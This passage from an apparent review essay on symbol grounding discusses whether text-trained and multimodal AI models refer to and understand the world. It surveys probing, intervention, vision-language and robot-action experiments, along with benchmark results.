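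This is a useful account of how inherited words could guide what a model writes, but the permutation argument still applies to a profile made of relations among words. If everything in the profile for "Paris" shifted together, all the distinctions and corrections would stay the same. The profile explains how the model uses the word, but Rhee needs the history of human dealings with Paris to explain which city the word refers to. Rhee acknowledges this by placing the source of grounding in human practice.

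### Which disputes are about reference

Suppose a text-only model tells Anna that baking soda removes tea stains from cups. The permutation argument, Mandelkern and Linzen's appeal to history and Cojocariu's objection about judges all bear on whether this sentence is about cups, so that facts about cups make it true or false. There is a good case that it is, because the text the model learned from is part of the same history that connects Anna's word to cups. The further claim that the model has internal states of its own that are about cups has less support, and depends on a contested theory of content and on what exactly the training selected.

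We can also ask whether the model understands what it told Anna. Bender and Koller's concern with communicative intent bears mainly on this question, as do Floridi and colleagues' demands for experience and responsibility. Piantadosi and Hill's conceptual roles are relevant if understanding consists in flexible use, but they wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks understanding requires experience.

Harnad uses "grounded" for the ability to pick out cups and deal with them, which nobody in this debate thinks a text-only model can do by itself. When he says that the model is ungrounded and Coelho Mollo and Millière say that it can be grounded, they are talking partly about different relations, so both claims could be true. Even if both were, we still wouldn't know whether the model understood its advice about the tea stains.

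## What experiments find inside text-trained models

Whether a text-only model has internal states about cups depends partly on what those states track. When Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, processes the name "Paris", each layer produces a list of 4,096 numbers for each token. To find out what these lists track, researchers can try to read them, or change them and see what happens.

Probing means training a simple reader on a model's internal states. To look for a map, for instance, researchers record the model's state for thousands of place names and fit a formula:

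latitude ≈ w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b

The h's are the numbers in the state, and the researchers choose the constants w and b to keep the errors small. They then test the formula on places they had left out. The usual score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as good as always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

A high score proves that a simple formula can extract latitude from the state. It doesn't prove that the model uses this information. An archaeologist can work out what a town ate from its rubbish heap, though nobody in the town ever consulted the heap. The answer may also have been easy to guess from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares a probe's score with a floor, which is what a reader can predict from simple features of the input, and a ceiling, which is the best score the whole input allows:

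share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In an intervention, researchers change a model's internal state and observe the output. If they alter the part that seems to encode a fact, and the model then behaves as though the fact were different, the model uses that part. They need a control, such as an equally large random change, because damage anywhere in a network can disturb its output.

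For each experiment, we can ask whether the model's internal state matches the structure of the world, whether the model uses that structure, and whether either result shows understanding.

### Colour words

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested whether text-only models arrange colour words the way sighted people arrange colours. They took 330 colour chips that 51 people had named in a survey and placed them in a three-dimensional colour space like that of the colour guessing game. They averaged the positions of the chips that people called "violet" to get one point for violet, and did the same for 17 other common colour words. They then put each word into 366 sentences of the form "the skirt is violet", ran the sentences through BERT, an early language model, and two similar models, and averaged each model's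 resulting states for each word.

Abdou and colleagues ranked the 153 possible pairs of 18 colour words by similarity in BERT and again by similarity in colour space. They compared the two rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and BERT's best layer scored 0.24. They also fitted a formula that predicted a colour chip's colour from its names. The share of variation it explained was 0.76 higher than when they shuffled the colours among the chips.

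The match is real but coarse. BERT's state for "violet" was close to those for "purple", "lavender" and "pink" and far from those for "olive" and "black", but the order within such groups was unreliable. Much simpler methods scored nearly as well. FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector based on the words it appears near, scored 0.23 and 0.72 on the same two measures. Plain counts of neighbouring words scored 0.11 to 0.17 and 0.70 to 0.72. So word co-occurrence already contained most of what the formula recovered.

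None of this tested whether BERT uses the arrangement of colour words. Knowing that violet is closer to purple than to olive is part of understanding "violet", and even people born blind can know it. But the arrangement alone doesn't show understanding, since a printed colour chart also puts violet next to purple.

### Directions in a rotated world

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, asked how much help a text-only model needs to apply its words to a new world. They gave GPT-3 and four smaller models prompts with small grids of zeros and a single 1, each labelled with the position of the 1, such as "northeast". Some prompts taught only part of a set of words, so a model might see examples of north and east and then have to label south and west. For colours, they paired names with the three-number codes that computers use, mostly for shades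 of red, and then tested the models on blues.

A model could pass from memory, because the web has many tables that pair colour names with codes. Patel and Pavlick therefore also rotated the worlds, moving all the labels together so that the relations between them stayed the same. If you are told that east is called "north", for example, you can work out that west is called "south". In the random worlds, they shuffled the labels, which destroyed these relations.

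The table gives GPT-3's accuracy on words not taught in the prompt. The figure in brackets is how often the correct answer was among the model's top three guesses.

| Words | Original world | Rotated worlds | Random world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, top and so on | 28% (64%) | 27% (65%) | 13% (21%) |
| Compass directions | 30% (60%) | 29% (61%) | 8% (9%) |
| Colours | 23% (34%) | 21% (36%) | 11% (13%) |

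The smaller models picked the right compass direction about as often as random guessing would, which is 13% of the time. The scoring was generous, since it counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red".

GPT-3 did as well in the rotated worlds as in the original, so memorised tables can't explain its success. The result also illustrates the permutation argument on a small scale, because GPT-3 could attach its direction words to the grid in several ways, and the examples in the prompt determined which one it used. The training text had supplied relations among the words, and a few examples then linked the whole set to a world, much as one voltmeter reading did for Sloman's two laws. However, the grids were themselves text, so the experiment didn't require GPT-3 to link direction words to anything outside text.

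Patel and Pavlick tested only behaviour, whereas *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) examined models' internal states. Simple probes recovered spatial relations between objects almost perfectly, and the states for these relations lay in a part of the model's internal space that resembled ordinary three-dimensional space. This arrangement is more informative than the probes' score, because a near-perfect score is easy to get if the input sentence already names the relation. The study then ran causal experiments, which bear on whether the model uses the arrangement.

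Working out "south" from "north" in an unfamiliar world is a modest case of flexible use, because GPT-3 had to apply a learned relation to a new situation. It did this unreliably, with 30% accuracy.

### The Othello board

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Players take turns placing a disc, which changes the colour of any line of the opponent's discs trapped between it and another of the player's own. The list of moves shows where the discs are, but working out their colours requires following all the flips.

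Li and colleagues trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Garg later calculated that a reader who knew who had placed each disc but ignored the flips could be right 80% of the time. The published linear probe, which uses a weighted sum like the latitude formula, was right 74% of the time, so it gave no evidence that the network follows the flips. A more complex probe closed 45% of the gap between the 80% floor and the ceiling.

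In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the earlier probes had been trained to read the wrong feature. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so the relevant feature at each step is whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. When they trained linear probes to read "mine", "theirs" or "empty", accuracy rose to 99%. By Garg's measure, this recovered 92% of the gap between a floor of 81% and perfect accuracy, so his analysis confirms this result even though it undermines the first linear one.

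The network also uses this information. When Li and colleagues changed its state so that the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc, the network favoured moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no real game could produce, so the network can't have been repeating games from its training.

The Othello network offers the best evidence so far that a model's internal states match the world and that the model uses them. It also does more than Brandom's wand, which lit up for "grivey" things when nothing followed from being grivey. For the network, a square's being "theirs" does imply that certain moves are legal, but it implies nothing else. The network can't explain a move or recognise a wooden Othello board, and few people would say that it understands the game.

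### Places, dates and pain

In a 2024 study, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for a similar structure in models trained on ordinary text. They probed Llama-2 models for the locations of 39,585 places and the death years of 37,539 historical figures, along with several smaller sets. Their probes reached an R² of 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for years. They concluded that the models had learned more than superficial statistics and had "the basic ingredients of a world model".

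Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this conclusion by replacing the model's states with fixed word vectors. One set came from GloVe, a method similar to fastText. For "New York", the test used the average of the vectors for "new" and "york", and no network processed the name. Barenholtz also tried vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. This table compares them on the same 5,984 places:

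| What the probe reads | R² for latitude and longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B, a small language model | 0.77 and 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km |

Much of the map comes from sorting places into countries. Guessing the average location for each place's country would score at least 0.96. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlated with true latitude at only 0.35 and with true longitude at 0.23. For historical figures, nothing Barenholtz tested put people from the same century in the right order to any useful degree.

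Barenholtz also looked at which words carried the signal. The names of eastern places had vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while western ones were closer to "ucla" and "purdue", the names of American universities. Garg found that short letter sequences in the names were enough for an R² of 0.61, presumably because Polish and Japanese place names look so different. The Llama-2 probes closed 63% to 77% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, so spelling alone does not explain the world-scale result. For places in New York City, the probes scored 0.22 and 0.36, against a baseline of 0.33. A probe could reach those scores using only borough names and numbers.

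Barenholtz acknowledges that the article vectors had an unfair advantage, because the researcher specified which Paris was meant and the vectors came from Wikipedia, which was also the source of the place list. They also match Pythia only on R², and their typical error is twice as large. Llama-2 is clearly more precise. Still, the comparison shows that a good probe score doesn't by itself show that a model has learned something beyond word statistics.

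But the statistics also reflect the world. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces the maps to how often place names occur together, which depends mainly on how far apart the places are. The same holds for dates. Given such statistics, simple word vectors provably form circles for the months, curved lines for historical years and curved sheets for maps, and the predictions carried over to larger models. So "superficial statistics" and "a map" may describe the same thing, since the way people write about places reflects their locations, and the model's states inherit a blurred version of that layout.

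Curvature may also explain the result of another of Barenholtz's tests, in which a probe trained on four continents had to place the fifth. With every representation, the probe did worse than always guessing the average. This could happen even with a single coherent map whose layout is right, because a linear formula fitted to one part of a curved surface can miss the rest.

*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) found signals of time and place in other models' vectors and took them as evidence of "grounded information about the real world". The vectors do carry information about the world, but so do GloVe's averages, and carrying information meets only the first of Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions for reference.

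Barenholtz ran a similar comparison for pain. In September 2026, Valen Tagliabue and colleagues had reported that the internal states of 25 language models can be used to distinguish sentences such as "The knife slices into my finger" from matched sentences about fear, sadness or neutral events. Given a random pain sentence and a random control, the pain sentence can be identified from the models' states 91% to 100% of the time, and from averaged word vectors 85% to 88% of the time. When Tagliabue and colleagues pushed the models' states in the "pain" direction, the models wrote first-person statements of worthlessness and failure, which word vectors can't do. This shows that the direction influences what the models write, but it can't show that anything feels pain, since a novelist's notes about a character's pain also influence what the character says.

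### Word ratings and free associations

Researchers can also compare models with people without looking inside the models. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used two large surveys in which people had rated words. One covered general properties, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. The other covered how much people experience a thing through each of six senses and through actions of five parts of the body. For "flower", someone might rate smell high and the torso low. Xu and colleagues had four models rate about 4,442 of these words, with instructions matched to the human ones.

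They then compared each run of a model with each individual person, and people with one another. The table counts the properties for which they found no evidence that a model agreed with a person less than another person would:

| Model | General (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, text only | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM, text only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4, text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
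| Gemini, text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The text-only models' ratings resembled people's for some general properties, but not for any of the senses or kinds of action. Xu and colleagues suggest that writers may rarely describe movements, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on properties that people associate with vision, and this association accounted for 70% of the variation in the gains. In the comparison between Gemini and PaLM, it accounted for 26%. Training on images is a plausible reason, but GPT-4 may have differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways that its developer didn't disclose. Gemini also learned from images, but it didn't reach the human standard for any sense.

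Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a task that involved rating 751 nouns on 14 properties, the best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings. The researchers estimated that the ratings of two groups of people would have a correlation of about 0.87. Larger models did better.

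They also gave the models a freer task, with a very different result. The task, which people had already done, was to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract words such as "justice". The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds: perception and action, emotions and inner states, social life, and purely verbal associations. They then checked whether models used each kind for the same words as people did. The best correlation was 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people, and larger models did no better. The models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer emotions and inner states, and they resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

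Language models did most of the sorting, but the scores barely changed when two of the researchers re-sorted some answers by hand. The leading models also accept images, so the gap between models and people isn't a clean measure of learning from text alone. Training on conversations and preferred answers also contributes to the gap, because models without it were moderately closer to people.

Chlapanis and colleagues then looked inside two small models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's state into many separate features. For most properties, they found a feature whose activity correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. When they forced such features to stay highly active in the 4B model, it listed more properties of the matching kind. The largest rise was 14.7%, for social properties. The models therefore have some of this information and can use it, but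 when they answer freely, they don't use it as people do.

This is evidence of a difference in what comes to mind, not of a lack of understanding. A lawyer and a released prisoner might list very different things for "justice", yet both could understand the word. Good ratings are also weak evidence of understanding, because someone born without a sense of smell could learn that flowers rate highly for smell.

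### Words for the scene and words for speech

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to observe how a model in training learns to link a word in a scene description to the same word in speech. They used transcripts of conversations with young children that included the transcribers' notes on what was happening. They gave each word two unrelated identification numbers, one for scene descriptions and one for speech, so that to an untrained model the two versions of "book" were as different as "book" and "train".

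After training, the model might read that a child asked for a new book, and then had to complete the child's sentence "I love this…". The researchers compared this with the same prompt in which the scene contained a toy. For each word they calculated

gain = log [p("book" spoken | book in the scene) / p("book" spoken | toy in the scene)]

and averaged it over ten prompts and 99 substitute nouns. A positive gain means that the right scene makes the right spoken word more likely. The gain grew steadily in transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, and in a newer design called Mamba-2. It barely appeared in LSTMs, an older design that squeezes everything it has read into one running summary.

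Memorising which tokens often occur near each other doesn't by itself explain the gain. Early in training, the gain depended heavily on how often a word's two forms had appeared together, but this dependence later weakened while the gain kept rising.

Wu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. In the middle layers, they found a handful that linked the scene word to the position where the model predicts the spoken word. Switching these heads off raised the model's average surprisal (−log p) for the correct word from 4.77 to 5.62, which roughly halves the word's probability. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left the surprisal at 4.76.

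The model therefore has a link and uses it, and the control makes this evidence much stronger than a probe score. But both ends of the link are tokens, and Wu and colleagues say the experiment can be seen as a study of how symbols connect to each other. They found similar heads when they replaced the scene descriptions with photographs, and there the model did connect words to data from images. Neither version shows that the model can do anything with "book" beyond predicting when someone will say it.

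### Text models compared with image models

If text carries the structure of the world, a model trained only on text and a model trained only on images should represent things in similar ways. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023) compared language models with fourteen vision models from three families and found that larger language models were more similar to the vision models. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues went further and proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains it, the hypothesis is that models of every kind come closer to a single representation of the world's statistical structure as they grow and improve.

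A common test uses 1,024 images with captions. For each image, researchers find the ten others most similar to it in the image model. They then find the ten captions most similar to its caption in the text model and count how many belong to the same ten images. If three match, that item scores 0.3. The score expected by chance is about 0.01. The test compares only similarities within each model, so the two models' numbers don't need to mean the same thing.

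*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the agreement between text and image models is mostly coarse. They agree about broad classes nearly as well as two models of the same kind do, but not about the order within a class. Agreement also falls as researchers add more images, which makes sense because a dog photo's nearest neighbours in a small collection may be any other dogs, while in a huge one they are dogs of the same breed in the same pose. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) uses a brown dog chasing a red ball and a brown dog chasing a blue one to illustrate the difficulty. Colour words and place names showed the same pattern, with good groups but poor order within them.

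Researchers disagree about whether better language models keep getting closer to image models. *Back into Plato's Cave* reports that the trend levels off for recent models, and that richer captions help only up to a point. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues if the captions are clean and informative enough. Both papers find that text and image models agree less with each other than models of the same kind do.

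Text itself may not be the main obstacle. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proved a version of the hypothesis for models that learn by predicting the representation of one text from another. With well-chosen pairs of texts, such a model reached the same agreement with an image model as next-word prediction on the same collection, using 42 times fewer training samples. A version with 109 million parameters agreed with image models better than every language model tested, including ones with 72 billion. Its training texts had accompanied images on the web, so they probably described visible things more than ordinary writing does.

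These scores measure whether two arrangements match, not whether the text model uses its arrangement to answer a question. Even a perfect match would not settle what "cup" refers to, because the image model also has only relations among its own states, plus whatever connects it to the photographs. A model that places "cup" near "mug" because the two look alike has learned something true about cups, but it may still be unable to work out that a cracked cup is no good for tea.

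## Models trained on images and robot actions

The comparisons between text models and image models used separate networks, some trained only on text and others only on images. A vision-language model learns from both, so it can link the word "cup" directly to photographs of cups. A vision-language-action model also learns from recorded robot movements, so it can direct a robot to pick up a cup.

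### Joining images to words

Contrastive training is a standard way to link images with words. It uses a large collection of captioned images and two neural networks, called encoders. One turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training makes the vectors of an image and its caption more similar, and those of mismatched images and captions less similar.

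Suppose the program is working on three photos with their captions. It calculates a similarity score for every combination, with these invented results:

| | "a red cup" | "a glass jar" | "a sleeping dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the cup | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Photo of the jar | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Photo of the dog | 0 | 1 | 4 |

For each photo, the program turns the row of scores into probabilities for the three captions. The cup photo's own caption gets e³/(e³ + e² + e⁰), or 0.705, so the penalty is −log 0.705 = 0.35. The program also works down the columns, calculating how probable each photo is given the caption. If sᵢⱼ is the score for image i and caption j, and there are N pairs, training reduces the average of all these penalties:

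loss = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [log(exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)) + log(exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ))]

The loss here is 0.20, and it would be 1.10 if all nine scores were equal. The largest penalty, 0.41, comes from "a glass jar", because this caption scores almost as high with the cup photo as with the jar photo. To reduce that penalty, the encoders have to represent a feature that distinguishes jars from cups.

After training on enough pairs, the encoders can sort new photos into cups and jars without anyone writing a rule for either. But they learn only what helps them tell apart captions in the same batch. Harnad made the same point about telling horses from other animals. A random batch will rarely include both "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog", so the encoders can do very well while ignoring word order.

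Two encoders can match pictures with captions, but they can't hold a conversation about a picture. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to add this ability. Developers put a small "projection layer" between a trained image encoder and a trained language model. The encoder produces vectors for different parts of the image, and the projection layer converts them to the size that the language model uses for its tokens. The language model then processes them along with the words, and developers continue training on images with text. Wu, Wu and colleagues instead trained models from scratch on text and images together, without a ready-made encoder. In their models, one layer turned each patch of 32 by 32 pixels directly into a vector.

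### Training a model to output movements

In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe a vision-language-action model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. They started with a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters and added a smaller network that produces movements. The model receives an instruction, images from up to four cameras and the positions of the robot's joints. It outputs 50 commands for the arms, which cover one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and then the model produces a new set from the latest images.

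The training data include recordings of people operating robots by remote control, attempts by earlier models, videos of people doing chores, and ordinary text and images from the web. For a robot recording, training increases

log p(the movements that came next | recent observations, prompt)

This has the same form as next-word prediction, with movements in place of words. Some of the recordings show failures, which the model shouldn't imitate. People therefore rated the recordings' quality from 1 to 5 and marked mistakes, and these labels became part of the prompt. When the robot is working, its prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes.

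In π0.7, training on movements changes the part of the model that handles language. That part is trained to predict movements that the developers have converted into tokens. It doesn't learn from the errors of the smaller movement network. Someone could instead attach a finished language model to a robot. The language model would write "pick up the cup" and a separate program would move the arm, but nothing in the language model would change if the gripper closed on air.

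Some systems combine the two designs. π0.7 can receive its step-by-step instructions from another model, and Google DeepMind has used one Gemini Robotics model to keep track of a job while another controlled a robot's arms and hands.

### Finding objects and following instructions

*Lost in the Grid* (2026) tested whether a model that can locate things in text can also locate them in pictures. It trained two copies of a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on the same 20,000 questions about game boards. One copy received every board as text and the other as an image.

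| Model | Correct positions from text | Correct positions from images |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 24.6% | 11.2% |
| Trained on text boards | 100% | 20.8% |
| Trained on image boards | 25.8% | 100% |

Both copies had learned the same questions and the same system of coordinates. But the copy trained on text could rarely apply this knowledge to images, even though it had learned from images before the experiment. This supports the view that a link to perception needs its own training, at least for a model of this size.

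*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model in November. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the company's results on more than 200 tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than those of an earlier baseline, but the absolute rates can't be worked out from these figures. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot took metal brackets from bins in the order the line needed them and put each in the right container. It succeeded 96% of the time, but Google DeepMind didn't disclose the number of attempts.

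Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. They gave robots 14 sequences of three to six instructions for chores such as tidying up and wiping spills, and π0.7 followed far more of them than the company's two previous models. Across all their experiments, success rates were often above 90% for tasks in the training data and between 60% and 80% for tasks that were new, or new to that type of robot. They admit that it is hard to be sure which tasks are really new when there is so much training data.

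A robot can appear to follow instructions when it is only doing what it usually does in that kind of scene. To check for this, Ai and colleagues told robots to put dishes in the bin and trash in the tub, the reverse of what robots did in the training data. Earlier models struggled, while π0.7 did much better. It also had to move food from a microwave to a fridge after training only on the reverse. For that task it depended on a separate image model, which generated images of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

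Other instructions described an object without naming it, such as the object someone would use to eat soup. π0.7 again did better than its predecessors. But it couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when given only that instruction, and a person had to talk it through the steps.

### Word order and relations

A model can recognise dogs and cats without being able to tell which one is chasing the other. Winoground, a 2022 test, was designed around this difference. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes it as 400 examples with very small differences in wording and image. Each example has two pictures and two captions, for instance one about a dog chasing a cat and one about a cat chasing a dog.

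As *BEiTScore* (2026) explains, the test has three scores. The text score counts how often a model picks the right caption for an image, and the image score counts how often it picks the right image for a caption. The group score counts how often it gets every choice in an example right. A model that scored the four image-caption pairs at random would do this one time in six, because both correct pairs have to score higher than both incorrect ones. Most of the models that Winoground's creators tested in 2022 did no better than this, while people scored 85.5%.

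Scores have risen a lot since then. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) gives GPT-4.1 a score of 69.75% with the old method and 91.38% with a new one that compares whole pairings. The new method uses the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two images, which leaves only two possible pairings, so a guess would be right half the time. GPT-4.1 covers 83% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score with the new method, and people cover 83% with the old one, so the model roughly matched people on this test.

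The early failures showed that models could link nouns to the right animals while making little use of how the words fitted together. The horse behind a striped fence poses the same problem. The later scores show that the problem isn't permanent. But a model can match "a dog chasing a cat" to the right photo without being able to work out that the cat probably wants to get away.

### Easy questions that models get wrong

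*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that are easy for people but were each answered wrongly by at least one of a panel of AI models. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of the ones in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four similar ones. Four people tried one question from each group, and 91% of their answers were right.

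The best five of the 18 models tested were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, better than the average person. Their average fell to 86% on a stricter measure, which requires a model to get all four questions in a group right four times each. Rare errors can cause a drop this large, since a model that got a random 1% of its answers wrong would get all 16 right only 85% of the time. But the errors were not all random, as about half of the shortfall across the models came from questions that a model got wrong on every try.

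Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). These figures are approximate because another AI model sorted the errors, but when a second model sorted them, the share for perception was nearly the same. Of the 303 counting errors, 173 were off by one or had a single wrong element. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses.

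Longer reasoning helped Gemini 4 Carbon much less with pictures than with text. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the model's reasoning effort, its score on the stricter measure fell by 42 points in mathematics and algorithms but by only 3 points in vision. More reasoning won't necessarily help a model find an object it has failed to detect, such as a half-hidden mug.

Most of these errors are failures of weak grounding, and they don't necessarily show that the models don't understand what they're looking at. Someone who needs glasses might also miscount the mugs but still know what a mug is. Another type of error, which made up 8% of the total, seems more relevant to understanding. In these cases, the model accepted a false premise or gave the usual answer to a well-known puzzle even though an important detail had been changed. People sometimes do this too. When asked about an event that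 never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty.

### Whether images improve a model's language

If a model's words lack something that perception could supply, training on images might improve its language, even when it answers questions about text. So far, the overall effect seems small. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) compared mixtures of text and data that included images, with up to 100 billion tokens of each. Adding images barely affected performance on text, while adding text improved the images the model generated.

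Wu, Wu and colleagues trained models on 250 billion tokens of text, with or without a further 75 billion tokens of images and accompanying text. Average scores on 16 text benchmarks were about the same, but the models trained with images did better at finding their way through mazes and maps described in words, and their lead grew with model size. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compares models that received images with otherwise matched models that did not receive the images' content. Overall language scores were again close, although the models given images did somewhat better at coding, general understanding and common sense.

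An improved score doesn't reveal whether a model uses anything it learned from images when it reads a text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, tested this with an intervention. They averaged a model's vectors for text and its vectors for images, and took the direction from one average to the other. Then they gave the model questions in words alone and removed that direction from its internal state:

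h ← h − (h · v)v

Here h is the state and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. Removing v from Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images, lowered accuracy on questions about following navigation instructions by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on formal logic expressions by 5.6 points. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. When Zhang and colleagues removed the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a similar model trained only on text, accuracy on the navigation questions fell by 2 points.

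This is good evidence that Chameleon-7B uses something shaped by images to reason about space in words. But Zhang and colleagues also found that text-only versions of another model, Qwen, already relied on a similar direction, which training on images only strengthened. They don't claim that any of the models forms a mental picture. The findings fit what Bedny and her colleagues observed in people born blind, who could learn a great deal about the visible world without seeing it.

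These comparisons are mostly about images, so they leave open whether learning to move a robot would do more for a model's language.

### Farkaš and colleagues on deep understanding

In *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?*, Farkaš, Vavrečka and Wermter (2025) argue that current models have at most a shallow understanding. They treat understanding as a matter of degree that we can test through behaviour, and they use "deep" to mean the human kind.

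Farkaš and colleagues base much of their case on how children learn. A child connects words to her own perceptions, actions and feelings from the beginning. She learns concrete words such as "dog" before abstract ones such as "democracy", and decides for herself what to pick up and try next. A typical model learns both kinds of words from text in no particular order, and its developers add images later. Farkaš and colleagues acknowledge that developers sometimes train models in stages, but object that people still choose the stages and collect the data in advance.

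They also argue that passive data can show which things occur together, but not what causes what. A child who wonders whether a cup will break can drop it, while a model trained on videos of cups has to rely on what other people dropped. Finally, they say that these models have no picture of the world apart from language, so they can't imagine rotating an object or reason without words.

Farkaš and colleagues' argument about childhood is hard to reconcile with their view that behaviour is the test of understanding. On that view, the order in which a model learned its words matters only if it affects what the model can do, and the evidence that it does is weak. Wu, Wu and colleagues trained their models on images and text together from the start, yet average language scores stayed about the same. Farkaš and colleagues could reply that ordinary benchmarks don't measure deep understanding, or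 that looking at pictures isn't the same as acting, but they would then need to specify a test that could show the difference.

The claim about imagination also seems too strong. Zhang and colleagues found that removing the direction they had identified made models worse at written tasks involving mental rotation and paper folding. So these models don't handle all such tasks the way they handle formal logic, even if they don't imagine anything as we do.

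The argument about causes is more persuasive, but robots weaken it. π0.7 learned partly from earlier models' attempts, including failures, so its training data include the results of robots' actions as well as what people did. But π0.7 doesn't learn while it is running. If it drops a cup, it won't be less likely to drop another later unless someone adds the recording to its training data.

Farkaš and colleagues think models could improve, but they expect better ones to need a larger role for movement, separate components for reasoning without language, and perhaps a particular body.

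### Whether success in the world supplies what text lacked

Coelho Mollo and Millière see models like Gemini Robotics and the π series as an important change from language models added onto robots. They argue that training selects some of the newer models' internal states because these states help the robot choose actions with the right results. This might answer Cojocariu's objection that a language model's training depends on what human judges believe, since whether a gripper picks up a cup doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs.

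However, π0.7 is trained to predict recorded movements, and its training formula doesn't directly measure success. Suppose an operator misjudges where a cup is and closes the gripper beside it. A state that tracked where the operator thought the cup was would predict this movement better than one that tracked where the cup actually was.

Someone labels the failed attempt as a mistake, and the model learns to produce different movements when its prompt specifies no mistakes. In recordings without mistakes, the gripper usually closes where the cup is. A person still applies the label, but seeing that a gripper is empty is much easier than knowing the temperature at which water boils on Everest. Physical Intelligence also used recordings from earlier models that had improved through trial and error. The cup's actual position therefore influences training more than it does for a language model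 that learns from people's preferences.

This makes π0.7 more likely than a text-only model to have states that are about the cups in front of it. It doesn't answer Farkaš and colleagues' objection, because a system can have states about a cup and still understand very little.

### Results that a labelling device could match

A result is evidence of weak grounding alone if a system that draws no conclusions from its labels, like Brandom's wand, could also achieve it. Such a system could match photos with captions, find a named piece on a board and, with a suitable arm, sort car parts or fetch cups in an unfamiliar kitchen. Higher scores on these tasks would mean a more reliable link between words and perception, but wouldn't show that the system could do anything else with the words.

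Finding the object someone would use to eat soup is different because the robot has to infer the object from its purpose. This is modest evidence of flexible use, unless the training data contained many similar requests. The test with the cracked cup would give better evidence if the robot had always used that cup for tea. If it chose another cup, it would have used the word "cracked" to decide what to do. That still wouldn't show that the robot experienced the word as meaningful or that anything was at stake for it.

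## How claims of machine understanding rely on grounding

Researchers who debate whether language models understand often don't say which kind of understanding they mean or whether it depends on a link to the world. As a result, some of them disagree less than they seem to.

### Claims on both sides

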